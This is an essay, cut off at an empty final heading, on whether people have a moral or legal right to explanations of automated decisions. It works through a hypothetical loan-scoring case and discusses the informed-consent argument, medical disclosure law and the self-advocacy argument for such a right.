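# The right to an explanation of automated decisions, and what explainable AI can deliver

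## What counts as an explanation, and what it would mean to have a right to one

A right to explanation is a person's right to have a company or public body explain a decision that it let a computer make about them. The idea became prominent after 2016, when the European Union approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on personal data that some commentators read as creating such a right. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since disagreed about whether the right exists, what an explanation would have to contain, and whether anyone can give a true one for the systems now in use.

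In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test. As Vredenburgh recounts in *The Right to Explanation*, Behm learned from a friend that he had been rated "red", the lowest score, and no employer ever gave him an explanation.

An invented case with open arithmetic is easier to reason about. Ana applies for a loan, and the lender's computer works out a score from three features (a feature is one item of information that the system uses):

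score = 0.6 × income in thousands of euros + 2 × years of credit history − 15 × missed payments

The lender grants loans to applicants who score 30 points or more. Ana earns €40,000 a year, has three years of credit history and has missed one payment, so she scores 24 + 6 − 15 = 15, and the computer sends her a refusal. The average applicant, with an income of €50,000, eight years of history and 0.2 missed payments, scores 43.

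Ana's refusal is an automated decision because a computer system made it with little or no human judgement in her case. She is the decision subject. The lender is the decision-maker because it uses the system and is responsible for its decisions.

### Rules that people write and rules that training produces

A credit officer could have chosen the weights 0.6, 2 and −15 by judgment, or the weights could have come from training. In training, the lender collects records of many past loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid, and a computer procedure adjusts the weights until the scores separate good loans from bad ones as well as they can. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, draw the same contrast between programming a computer by hand with explicit rules and using it to find relationships in a large set of examples.

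The difference matters when Ana asks why a missed payment lowers her score by 15 points. A credit officer can answer by describing how borrowers behave. If training produced the 15, the immediate answer is that 15 fitted the old loans better than 14 or 16 did. People still made choices in building the model, such as which loans to train it on and what to count as a bad loan. Selbst and Barocas argue that anyone who wants to know why the rules are what they are has to examine that process as well as the model.

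Real models are usually much bigger than Ana's. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe credit decisions with a weighted sum of the same form and note that thousands of weights are not unusual. Deep learning models pass the inputs through many layers of calculation instead of using a single weighted sum, so how much one feature matters depends on all the others.

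Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect how easily a person can follow a model, and Ana's score is easy to follow on all four. It is linear, so another €1,000 of income adds 0.6 points whether she earns €20,000 or €200,000. It is monotonic, because another missed payment always lowers the score. It is continuous, so small changes in her circumstances make small changes in the score. Its dimensionality, the number of features, is only three. The lender's decision, however, is not continuous, because the cut-off means she is refused a loan at 29.9 points and gets one at 30.

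The four properties all help a person run the model in her head and get the right output. A model simple enough for this is called interpretable. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to result, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. To explain a result from a complex black-box model, engineers generally need to run a second procedure afterwards, which produces a post hoc explanation. This explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what the model actually did. That is hardly a concern with Ana's formula, because the sum that produced the refusal also explains it.

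### Why people cannot see the rule

Secrecy, complexity and lack of expertise can each keep Ana from understanding why she was refused, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Selbst and Barocas adapt this division from the researcher Jenna Burrell.

A lender can conceal that it uses a scoring system, or disclose the system but hide how it works. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither kind of secrecy requires a computer. Companies usually defend this by saying that the formula is a trade secret, or that applicants who knew it would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distrust both defences. They count behaviour as gaming only if it gets someone an unwarranted good result, so an applicant who learns how much a missed payment lowers their score and starts paying on time is not gaming the system. They also argue that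 a decision-maker can use either defence to hide bias or inefficiency, so regulators should not accept such claims at face value.

Suppose the lender agrees to send Ana its source code. She won't understand it unless she can program. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes more teaching of computational thinking, and independent experts who advise the people affected. But if the model is complex enough, an expert with the complete code may not understand it either. Selbst and Barocas reserve the word "inscrutable" for models whose rules are too numerous and too entangled for anyone to take in. The main remedy in *The Tyranny of Data?* is to use a simpler kind of model, which may be less accurate.

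These obstacles can also combine. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) observes that a company may conceal a model that nobody could have understood anyway. As part of a school reform effort begun in 2009, Washington, D.C., rated its teachers with a model called IMPACT and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and according to Vredenburgh, the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the further problem of retraining, since developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it.

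Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate how much complexity limits disclosure. Even for the most opaque model, a decision-maker can disclose what data it was trained on, what the main design choices were and how often the system makes mistakes for different groups. That seems right, and it removes a common excuse for disclosing nothing. But these facts describe the system as a whole and would not explain why Ana scored 15.

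### Before or after, general or specific

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, sort explanations by their timing and by their content. A before-the-fact explanation comes before the decision and an after-the-fact explanation comes once the decision exists. A general explanation is an account of how the system works for everyone, while a specific explanation is an account of why this person got this result. For Ana the combinations look like this:

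| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | "We score income, credit history and missed payments, and we lend at 30 points." | Impossible: there is no result yet. |
| After the decision | The same account, or a new one if the lender has changed the formula. | "You scored 15. Your missed payment cost you 15 points." |

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation given before the lender has run Ana's application can only be general, because there is no specific decision to explain yet. They concede that if a lender fully discloses a simple or linear model, people can in principle predict the grounds of a decision before it is made. Ana could then calculate in advance that her missed payment would lead to a refusal.

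She would only have a forecast, though, and it could be wrong. If the lender had a record of a second missed payment that she didn't know about, she would score 0, and her forecast would have left out half of what counted against her. For a formula this small, the impossibility of explaining a decision before it is made is mostly a point of logic. It matters in practice when nobody can run the model by hand, because then a person can't even forecast the result and has to wait until the system has decided her case to learn about it.

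Kim and Routledge define the difference between general and specific explanations exactly. In a weighted sum, the general explanation consists of the weights, or of the largest ones if there are thousands. The specific explanation consists of each weight multiplied by the person's own value, which for Ana gives +24, +6 and −15. Ana's three years of credit history add 6 points, so in one sense they helped her. They count against her only by comparison with the average applicant, who gets 16 points from the same feature. Feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its share in the result, all require a choice of comparison like this one.

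A general explanation can be accurate without answering the person's question. When Apple launched its credit card in August 2019, David and Jamie Hansson both applied. They filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, but his credit limit was twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Apple's partner Goldman Sachs said that it does not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge treat this statement as a very generic explanation after the fact. Even if it was true of every applicant, it did not identify the features that determined Jamie Hansson's limit.

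### Causes, motives and justifications

There are also different kinds of answer to Ana's "why". A causal explanation tells her what produced the refusal. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) concentrates on this kind. It defines an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, and says that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. The first is what the main factors were. For Ana, only the missed payment took points away, at −15. The second is whether changing one factor would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, Ana would have scored exactly 30 and got the loan, and a statement of that form is a counterfactual explanation. The third is why two similar cases ended differently. Another applicant with the same credit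 history and the same missed payment got a loan because she earns €65,000, which brings her score to 30.

Philosophers distinguish causes from reasons, and motivating reasons from normative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* roughly defines motivating reasons as those that a person takes to favour her action and that guide her in doing it. A cause need not be a motivating reason. In an example of Vredenburgh's, Aruna is ill and so fails to collect her friend from the airport. The illness explains her absence, but she did not act on it as a reason. Normative reasons favour or justify an act in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer, whether or not anybody acted on them.

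A reason that could justify a decision may not be the reason it was made. Suppose a human loan officer turns Ana down because he dislikes her accent and writes "missed payment" in the file. The missed payment may well justify a refusal, but it played no part in his decision.

A formula has no motives, but Ana can ask the people who adopted it about theirs, such as whether they wanted fewer defaults or fewer staff. In a looser sense, the weights and values that actually produced her score take the place of motivating reasons, and this looser sense is the one that matters for faithfulness. An explanation that names a respectable factor that played no part in the result has the same fault as the officer's note.

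Ana can follow every step of the sum and still want a justification for it, such as why one missed payment should cancel out €25,000 of income. Selbst and Barocas think that machine learning makes such questions harder to answer, because part of its value lies in finding patterns that people would not have thought of. They call a model nonintuitive when a person can see the statistical relationship it uses but cannot give a sensible reason for it. If Ana's lender gave points for the hour at which she filled in the form, she could calculate her score just as easily but would have no idea whether the formula was reasonable. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could "justify evaluating people by a measure" that they could not explain. A full account of IMPACT's arithmetic would have answered only part of her complaint.

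### What a right would add

Anyone may ask a lender for its reasons. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, whose system the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out, would have called this a privilege. A person has a privilege to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. If Ana has only a privilege to ask, the lender wrongs nobody by ignoring her. She has a claim that the lender explain if and only if the lender has a duty to her to explain. Vredenburgh argues that a right to an explanation must be a claim, because a mere privilege would leave every explanation to the discretion of the decision-maker, who may have something to hide.

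A right to an explanation can rest on moral reasons or on the laws of a particular society, so Ana may have a moral right without a legal one, or the reverse. Kim and Routledge ask about the moral right, and hope that legislators will recognise it. Wachter and colleagues ask about the legal right, and insist that lawmakers must establish a duty beyond doubt before anyone can fairly fine a company for neglecting it. They deny that the GDPR imposes a duty to explain specific decisions, but Selbst and Powles (2017) dispute this reading in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*.

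A duty to explain also burdens the decision-maker, and not every decision calls for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to require an explanation when the decision affects someone else, when there is value in knowing whether it was a mistake, and when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. Ana's case meets the first two conditions, because the refusal affects her and she could have a false record corrected. The third condition fits automated decisions less well. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, Ana has no reason to suspect an error until somebody tells her that a missed payment counted against her. She may still have a claim to an explanation, since Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat no single condition as decisive and accept distrust of the system as a reason to ask.

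Whether the lender owes Ana an explanation is a moral question that no statute or experiment can settle. Statutes and court rulings establish what a given country's law requires of the lender, which may be more or less than it morally owes her. To find out whether an explanation accurately describes the model, researchers need mathematical proofs or computer tests that compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Ana's opinion cannot settle this. An accurate explanation may still be of no use to her. Experiments can show whether explanations help people understand decisions or catch more mistakes, though usually under tidier conditions than a refused borrower faces. Evidence of what lenders, employers and public agencies actually tell people comes from records of systems in use: the letters these organisations send, the complaints they receive and the answers they give.

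## The argument from informed consent in medicine: Kim and Routledge

Patients have a right to know what an operation involves before they agree to it. Kim and Routledge argue that the moral reasons for this right also oblige companies to explain automated decisions, both before and after making them. Their first premise is that informed consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete without an assurance of trust, especially when the company will use people's data in ways nobody can predict. Their second is that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is "unique in helping give an assurance" of this kind. They conclude that a right to an explanation after the decision uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

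If the argument works, Ana's claim against the lender follows from the consent that the lender already asks her for when she applies, so it needs no new moral principle.

### What a person can agree to in advance

Kim and Routledge describe consent as a four-part relation in which A consents to B's doing φ under explanation ψ. Here A is Ana, B is the lender, φ is the processing of her personal data, and ψ is the lender's general account of what data it will use and how. Her consent gives the lender a permission it would otherwise lack, but only if she is competent, chooses voluntarily and learns enough about φ from ψ. Informed consent therefore already includes a right to a general explanation before the data is processed, and Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation would be nothing new if it included only this.

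The usual defence of informed consent appeals to autonomy, which Kim and Routledge understand as self-governance. A patient who knows the risks of an operation and the alternatives can govern what happens to her body. Bioethics textbooks give this as the main justification, according to *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics*, although the field has no settled account of what consent is for.

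In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the defence. She points out that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent-minded ones, so their purpose can't be to secure autonomy. She thinks their purpose is to give people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them.

She also argues that consent can never be completely specific. People consent to an action under some description, without consenting to everything that follows from that description. Parents at Alder Hey Hospital in Liverpool had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children, and protested when they learned that doctors had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic. Similarly, Ana may agree that the lender will use her payment record to assess her without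 agreeing that one missed payment will cancel out €25,000 of income. A longer form would not remove the problem, because more detail can always be added, and too much makes it harder for people to consent to anything.

Kim and Routledge quote O'Neill's remark that the "quest for perfect specificity" must fail, but they insert the words "in an ex ante manner", meaning before the fact. This changes her reason. O'Neill thinks the quest fails because a description can always be extended, which would be true even if everyone knew the future. Kim and Routledge worry about ignorance of the future. A system may adapt to new data, the company may find new uses for old data, and the results may turn out to be discriminatory even though nobody intended this or was negligent. O'Neill comes closer to their concern in an earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), where she warned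 that consent might justify even less as information technologies came to handle more personal data.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is endless detail, a company can give people a short, accurate account and let them ask for more until they are satisfied. O'Neill recommends this, together with easy ways to withdraw consent. If the problem is that the company does not know what its system will do, it cannot give more detail at the time of consent and has to explain later. The argument for a right to after-the-fact explanation depends on this second diagnosis.

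Kim and Routledge allow that people can perhaps consent to risks they know nothing about, just by saying that they do, but they argue that the quality of the consent matters. They cite the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of rules for experiments on people, which makes everyone who runs an experiment personally responsible for determining the quality of the subjects' consent.

How much of this applies to Ana depends on the lender's model. The formula has three weights and does not change between her application and the decision, so the lender could print it on the application form. Little would then be unforeseen except mistakes in her records. The first premise is much stronger for an online platform that keeps learning from its users and finding new uses for their data.

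Kim and Routledge are also not quite consistent about medicine. They use O'Neill to argue that doctors can't fully describe risks in advance, but later say that algorithms are special because a doctor can typically give a reasonably complete explanation beforehand and a company cannot. Both claims can be true if the difference is one of degree, but then they need to show how much unpredictability makes consent inadequate, which they don't do.

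### Consent as an invitation to trust

Kim and Routledge replace autonomy with trust. They say trust has three conditions: Ana accepts a risk by relying on the lender's discretion, she is optimistic that the lender is competent, and she is optimistic that it has some positive commitment towards her. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment is. On the goodwill account, the trusted party cares about the person who trusts. Kim and Routledge think it unreasonable to expect this from a business, so they adopt the participant stance account, which treats trust as an attitude, like blame, that people take towards those they hold responsible. On this account, Ana can reasonably trust the lender if it is ready to answer for itself when it violates the expectations their relationship has created.

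Asking for consent creates such expectations much as a promise does. Breaking a promise is wrong because the promisor invited someone's trust and then betrayed it. According to Kim and Routledge, a company that asks for people's data without being able to say exactly what will happen to it likewise invites them to trust that the company will follow the rules. They present this as a conceptual claim about what consent presupposes, not a prediction about how much users will trust anyone.

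This protects Kim and Routledge from some objections to a more common argument, that informed consent helps maintain public trust in medicine. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, imagines a nurse who could slip a beneficial drug into a sleeping patient's drip after the patient has refused it. If nobody finds out, public trust does not suffer, yet most people think the nurse would act wrongly. On Kim and Routledge's account, the nurse breaks a commitment even if nobody discovers it. Eyal also observes that some people already trust doctors too much, and that full disclosure, such as revealing a researcher's financial interests, may lower trust. Kim and Routledge can welcome that result, since they want people to be able to withdraw trust from those who don't deserve it.

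Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that a company's business reasons for wanting more trust give it no moral duty to explain. Only warranted trust, placed in someone trustworthy, can support such a duty. Cheon adds that a trustworthy party must be competent and must also treat someone's reliance on it as a reason to act. A scoring formula can't respond to reliance in this way, so Ana would have to trust the people and procedures around the formula, and she needs some evidence about them. Kim and Routledge say that a company can provide this evidence by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

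### The two rights

Kim and Routledge argue that when a company harms or wrongs someone through an automated system, that person has a right to a remedial explanation. She can require the company to tell her, in terms she can understand, what happened and why. They give two reasons why a remedy such as money is not enough on its own. First, without a specific account, nobody can tell who was responsible or what needs correcting. Second, a proper remedy often includes an apology, which is not genuine unless it comes with an explanation. Apple's customer service gave Jamie Hansson neither an apology nor an explanation when it blamed the algorithm for her credit limit.

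The other right is to an updating explanation, which people can request without having suffered any harm. The model for it is a case in which a surgeon removes tissue with the patient's consent and researchers later find a use for it that nobody had foreseen. The patient couldn't have agreed to this use at the time of the operation, so Kim and Routledge hold that she should be able to veto it when it comes up. A person whose data a company reuses is in a similar position. In their example, a student who has used a job search engine for a year reads that algorithms can discriminate against women. She wonders what the site has been doing with her data and whether it has affected the jobs she sees.

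Kim and Routledge offer several reasons for giving her an answer. A right to a remedial explanation would have no practical effect if people could not look into their suspicions. The company's system may be influencing her all the time, even if it does her no harm. And reasonable trust has to change with the evidence, so a person who decided to trust a company last year needs new information to decide whether to keep trusting it.

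Kim and Routledge sort people into three types according to how the processing affects them:

| Type of person | Example | Right | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Jamie Hansson | Remedial and updating | Specific |
| Influenced but not harmed | Someone who sees targeted advertisements | Updating only | Moderately specific |
| Neither, but supplies data that benefit others | Someone who picks out traffic lights to prove to a website that she is human | Updating only | Less specific |

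The third type is the most doubtful. Kim and Routledge point out that the traffic-light answers could help to train military drones, and that a person who objects to this needs to know about it. But they concede that one record among a billion has a negligible effect on a model, which seems to leave nothing specific to explain. By contrast, O'Neill said in a discussion of her paper that it was absurd to insist on specific consent for the use of anonymised data, and that general consent should be enough, given proper safeguards.

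It is unclear which row Ana belongs in, because the paper does not define harm. If losing a loan counts as harm, every refused applicant has a right to a remedial explanation, even those the lender was right to refuse. If only a wrong counts, a refusal based on a namesake's missed payment would qualify, but Ana can't show this without an explanation. Kim and Routledge would have her use the updating right to find out. According to the table, however, an unharmed person gets only a moderately specific explanation, from which she might learn only that the lender considers payment records. Elsewhere in the paper, they attach both general and specific explanations to both rights, and Ana needs a specific one to find out whether she was wronged.

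### What doctors have to disclose

Kim and Routledge also use medicine to answer the complaint that algorithms are too technical to explain. Doctors can describe the difference between surgery and radiation treatment without the technical details of either, and they don't have to explain how the hospital cleans its floors. Kim and Routledge infer that companies should describe their systems at a suitable level and need not hand over their code. They expect a new profession of "data interpreters" to provide these descriptions. Their only general standard for an after-the-fact explanation is that it must be intelligible and relevant.

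Courts have had to say more precisely what patients need to know. *Canterbury v Spence* began when a 19-year-old with severe back pain had a spinal operation that left him with permanent disabilities. According to PolyU's summary of the case, he had not asked about the risks, and his mother had heard that the operation was "not any more serious than any other operation". In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it in deciding about the treatment. The court did not require doctors to disclose every remote risk. It also refused to let the medical profession's customs determine what patients are told, since that would leave the matter to doctors alone.

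The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk, because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean and that having one was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures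 on consent forms.

These rulings make "relevant" more definite by tying it to what the person concerned would care about, and they suggest that companies should not set the standard themselves. *Do Physicians Have a Duty to Discuss Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs* describes how many countries have moved from asking what doctors think relevant to asking what a reasonable patient needs. Kim and Routledge are encouraged that technology companies are discussing codes of ethics. But Montgomery's doctor withheld the information precisely because patients would have acted on it, which shows the weakness of relying on such codes. A lender would have a similar motive if it expected well-informed applicants to dispute their refusals.

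Medical law supports Kim and Routledge much less on the timing of explanations. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor must disclose material risks before a patient chooses whether to undergo a treatment. The patient can recover damages only if an undisclosed risk materialises and a prudent person who had known of it would have refused the treatment. Ana, by contrast, wants to know why somebody else has already made a choice about her. The materiality test could still help her if it covered what she has to decide next, such as whether to dispute a record or apply elsewhere, but this would extend the medical rule to a new kind of case.

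Medical practice also falls short of the model. *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and 'Consumers Exercising Choices'* observes that patients are often anxious and dependent when they consent, and seldom resemble the calm decision-makers the doctrine assumes. Doctors who use AI may also be unable to explain its results. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (2026), Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and highlights the parts of the scan that influenced it most. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist doesn't know. A doctor who compares surgery with radiation is simplifying something she understands, but this radiologist has no such understanding to simplify.

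Ankolekar doubts that more technical detail would help such patients. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty in finding, understanding or using health information. She proposes that an explanation should cover the system's recommendation and the decision it is for, its confidence and what that means in practice, important limitations such as poorer performance for some groups, and the alternatives. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer questions about these points. Most of this would count as material under the *Montgomery* test, but almost none of it describes how the model reached its result. Such an explanation may be enough for a patient choosing a treatment. Ana has no treatment to choose, and she needs to hear about the 15 points for the missed payment.

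Kim and Routledge acknowledge that it may be technically difficult to explain complex models more than superficially. They answer that research on explainable AI is growing, and that companies have their own reasons to invest in it, because understanding a model helps engineers notice when it has learned accidental patterns in the training data. They also admit that researchers have no agreed criteria for a good explanation. They do not think these problems weaken the duty. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Businesses Have a Moral Duty to Explain How Algorithms Make Decisions* (2021), Routledge calls the right "an ethical obligation apart from bottom-line impact". Cheon thinks that other duties can outweigh this one, and that in medical diagnosis a more accurate system may justifiably take priority over an explainable one. If so, medicine is an awkward model for a strong right to explanation.

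### The two formulas, applied to Ana

Kim and Routledge show what an after-the-fact explanation could contain by using a weighted sum like the one that refused Ana:

yᵢ = β₁xᵢ,₁ + β₂xᵢ,₂ + … + β_K xᵢ,_K

Here yᵢ is the result for person i, each β is a weight, each x is that person's value for one feature, and K is the number of features. A general explanation would name the five or ten features with the largest positive weights and the five or ten with the most negative weights. Ana's lender uses only three features, so it can list all the weights.

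The order of such a list depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of euros, the weight on income would rise from 0.6 to 6 and exceed the 2 for credit history, although nobody's score would change. In a footnote, Kim and Routledge require the lender to put all the features on a common scale first, usually with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They also warn that a literal list of weights may be inadequate. If a model discriminates against women through correlated features, a list that names only those features would hide the discrimination.

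In the specific explanation, the lender would report the features with the largest impact, which is Kim and Routledge's term for a feature's weight multiplied by its value. Ana's short credit history ranks last, at +6, behind her income at +24 and her missed payment at −15.

This conflicts with the example that Kim and Routledge use to illustrate the formula. They imagine an applicant with a particularly short credit history and a model that gives credit history a moderate weight, and they say that the combination is an important component of the decision. In ordinary units, the formula implies the opposite, because a shorter history gives a smaller product. An applicant with no credit history gets an impact of zero, so the lender would leave credit history out of the explanation even though the applicant scored 16 points less on it than the average applicant. Their example works if the values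 are also on the common scale. This amounts to comparing Ana with the average applicant, and it moves her credit history up to second place, behind the missed payment.

The slip is easy to fix and does not affect the moral argument. But a lender that applied the formula as written would tell Ana that her income was the biggest factor in her refusal, even though it added 24 points to her score.

### Is the assurance unique?

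The second premise is that readiness to explain is unique in helping to assure people. Later in the paper, Kim and Routledge call it a fitting sign of trustworthiness, "although perhaps not exhaustive". This is more plausible, but it allows for other forms of assurance. An independent auditor could test the lender's system and publish its error rate. A law could make the lender pay for every mistaken refusal. Kim and Routledge themselves say that drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration assures patients of the quality of their consent. Yet patients rely on some approved drugs even though nobody knows how they work. Kim and Routledge suggest that companies could also explain their algorithms to a trusted third party such as the government. Such an assurance might satisfy Ana without giving her any information about her own case.

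An explanation may still be unique in a weaker sense, because only an explanation of her own refusal lets Ana compare the lender's grounds with what she knows about her life. She may be the only person who knows that she never missed a payment. If an auditor reports that 2% of refusals are mistaken, she still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, and compensation doesn't help her until someone has found the mistake. This is a good reason to give her an explanation, but it doesn't show that she can't reasonably trust the lender without one. If an ombudsman re-examined any refusal on request and checked the records with the applicant, she might have adequate grounds for trust without learning her score. So the defensible premise is that a company owes people some adequate assurance, and that explanations are often a good way to give it.

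Kim and Routledge discuss a shorter argument that would avoid the problem. The argument is that people have a right to withdraw their data and a right to fair redress, and they need explanations to use these rights. Kim and Routledge agree, but think this leaves unexplained why people have those rights. That is a fair philosophical objection, but anyone who already accepts the two rights can use the shorter argument without claiming that explanations are unique.

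To warrant trust, an explanation must also be good evidence. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations build trust between people only when the listener can test them, perhaps with an expert's help, and the explainer expects to keep dealing with the listener. Someone who explains only once has little to lose by giving a false account. Ana may apply to this lender only once. The lender deals with thousands of applicants and could lose their trust by giving a false explanation, but only if they can compare the explanations they receive or someone checks on their behalf. Much of the assurance Ana gets from her right to an explanation may therefore depend on audits.

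The explainer and the listener may also want different things from an explanation. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) describes apps that advise people on whether and where to seek medical care. The explanations are meant to make users trust the advice enough to follow it, and so reduce the burden on the health system, while the users want to know what is causing their symptoms. An explanation designed to win trust can do so without giving users good reason to trust the advice.

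### Where the company needs no consent

Kim and Routledge accept that an argument from consent applies only where someone needs consent. They say, for example, that it is pointless to ask the other owner for permission to ride a bicycle you own together. They conclude that when consent is unnecessary, or there is a good reason to do without it, a right to explanation "loses much of its normative ground".

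This is a large concession, because much of what governments do needs no individual's consent. A tax office doesn't ask people whether it may inspect their returns, and a welfare agency looking for fraud can't realistically let claimants opt out. O'Neill makes a similar point about public health, where drinking water standards and quarantine rules have to be the same for everybody. Kim and Routledge mention a traveller whom an algorithm selects for extra screening at a security checkpoint, and call this an interesting test, but they do not say what would justify an explanation to her. They argue that the public needs explanations of important algorithms in order to debate policy, but admit that this "might stretch the analogy" with informed consent. Their argument therefore gives the least help to people who cannot refuse to deal with the decision-maker.

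Private decisions raise the problem in a milder form. The lender needs Ana's consent to process her data, but not to refuse her a loan. Her consent therefore supports an explanation of what the lender did with her data more directly than an explanation of the refusal. In a loan decision, the two explanations may be nearly the same. But if a loan officer read Ana's file with her permission and then refused her on a whim, the officer would have used no data to decide, and her consent to data processing would give her no claim to be told about the whim.

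The consent must also be voluntary. O'Neill notes that vulnerable and dependent people may fully understand what they are agreeing to and still be unable to refuse. Kyle Behm could have avoided the personality test only by not applying for the jobs. Kim and Routledge list voluntariness among the conditions of valid consent, but they focus much more on the missing information. An explanation supplies information, but it can't make people free to refuse.

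### Whether lenders are like doctors

A critic can also object that doctors owe their patients more than companies owe their customers. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* based the duty to disclose partly on a patient's trust in her doctor, which brings obligations "beyond those associated with armslength transactions", in which each side looks after its own interests. A loan application is normally an arm's-length transaction.

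Kim and Routledge reply that companies entrusted with people's data are trustees, as doctors are. They concede that most technology companies lack medicine's ethos of public service, but point out that medicine also took many decades to develop one. They also compare people who hand over their data to company shareholders. Shareholders rely on others to manage the firm's assets, so the law gives them rights to information, such as regular reports and an annual meeting. Kim and Routledge think that people who hand over their data should perhaps have similar rights, but acknowledge that this idea needs much more support.

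The reply works better for data than for decisions. Ana can reasonably expect a lender to look after her bank records for her benefit, keeping them secure and not selling them. But the lender scores her application to protect itself against her. Its managers are supposed to run the firm in the interests of its shareholders, and nobody thinks they should decide on loans in the interests of the applicants.

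In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that patients in a well-functioning health system can trust doctors without monitoring every decision, partly because doctors and patients want the same thing. People subject to computational systems often lack this common interest, and often lack evidence that the systems work. This difference weakens the analogy with medicine but not the case for explanations, because if Ana has less reason to trust the lender than to trust her doctor, she has more need to know what the lender did.

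Kim and Routledge acknowledge that this problem is hardest with companies that make their money by tracking people, manipulating their emotions and selling their data. It is doubtful whether anyone could reasonably trust such companies, with or without explanations. Kim and Routledge do not believe that a right to explanation can fundamentally solve this, but they call it a useful starting point because users who learn how a company has treated their data can adjust their trust.

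An explanation from such a company would give the user a reason to withdraw her consent rather than complete it. That is useful only if withdrawing changes something. O'Neill wanted people to be able to withdraw their consent wherever possible, but she noted that a patient whose appendix has been removed can't have it put back. Ana can ask the lender to delete her data, but she will still have been refused the loan, and other lenders will refuse her too if they use much the same formula.

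## The arguments from self-advocacy and democratic legitimacy

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts with people who cannot refuse to deal with a decision-maker, whom the consent argument helps least. It uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what individuals or institutions may do at their own discretion. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. It must also impose only a tolerable burden, which for Vredenburgh means that nobody could reasonably reject it, including the decision-makers who have to give the explanations.

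She begins with what people need to know to look after themselves in large institutions, rather than with a theory of explanation, and derives the content of the right from that.

### The interest in informed self-advocacy

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday and execute him a year later without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh thinks part of the horror is that K. has no say in the rules, cannot adjust his behaviour to rules he doesn't know, and cannot contest a mistake. She calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy, and its three parts representation, agency and accountability.

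For Ana, representation could mean persuading the lender that a single missed payment should count for less. She has no claim to an equal vote on a private company's rules, but she has a stake in whether the company considers her interests. Agency would mean planning how to qualify for a loan in three years. Accountability would mean getting the lender to remove a missed payment that belongs to someone else with her name. Agency depends partly on accountability, because spending years building a credit history makes sense only if mistakes along the way can be corrected.

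Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. People high up in a hierarchy make the rules and have discretion in applying them, while knowledge of the rules is scattered through the organisation. They may abuse their power, and even if they mean well, they know little about the interests of the people affected. An institution is non-voluntary if it unavoidably coerces or manipulates people, or if it distributes goods that people can't reasonably do without. Ana can turn down any one lender, but she can't avoid lenders altogether if she needs credit to carry out her plans.

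This argument doesn't depend on computers, and Vredenburgh applies it equally to opaque bureaucracies. *Explanation and agency* reaches a similar conclusion, which it calls the symmetry thesis. On this thesis, machines give people no special reason to have a right to explanation, because people already have a general moral right to one when somebody makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they don't understand. On either view, a loan officer who turns Ana down because of her accent owes her an explanation just as much as a lender that uses a formula does.

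### What decision-makers owe

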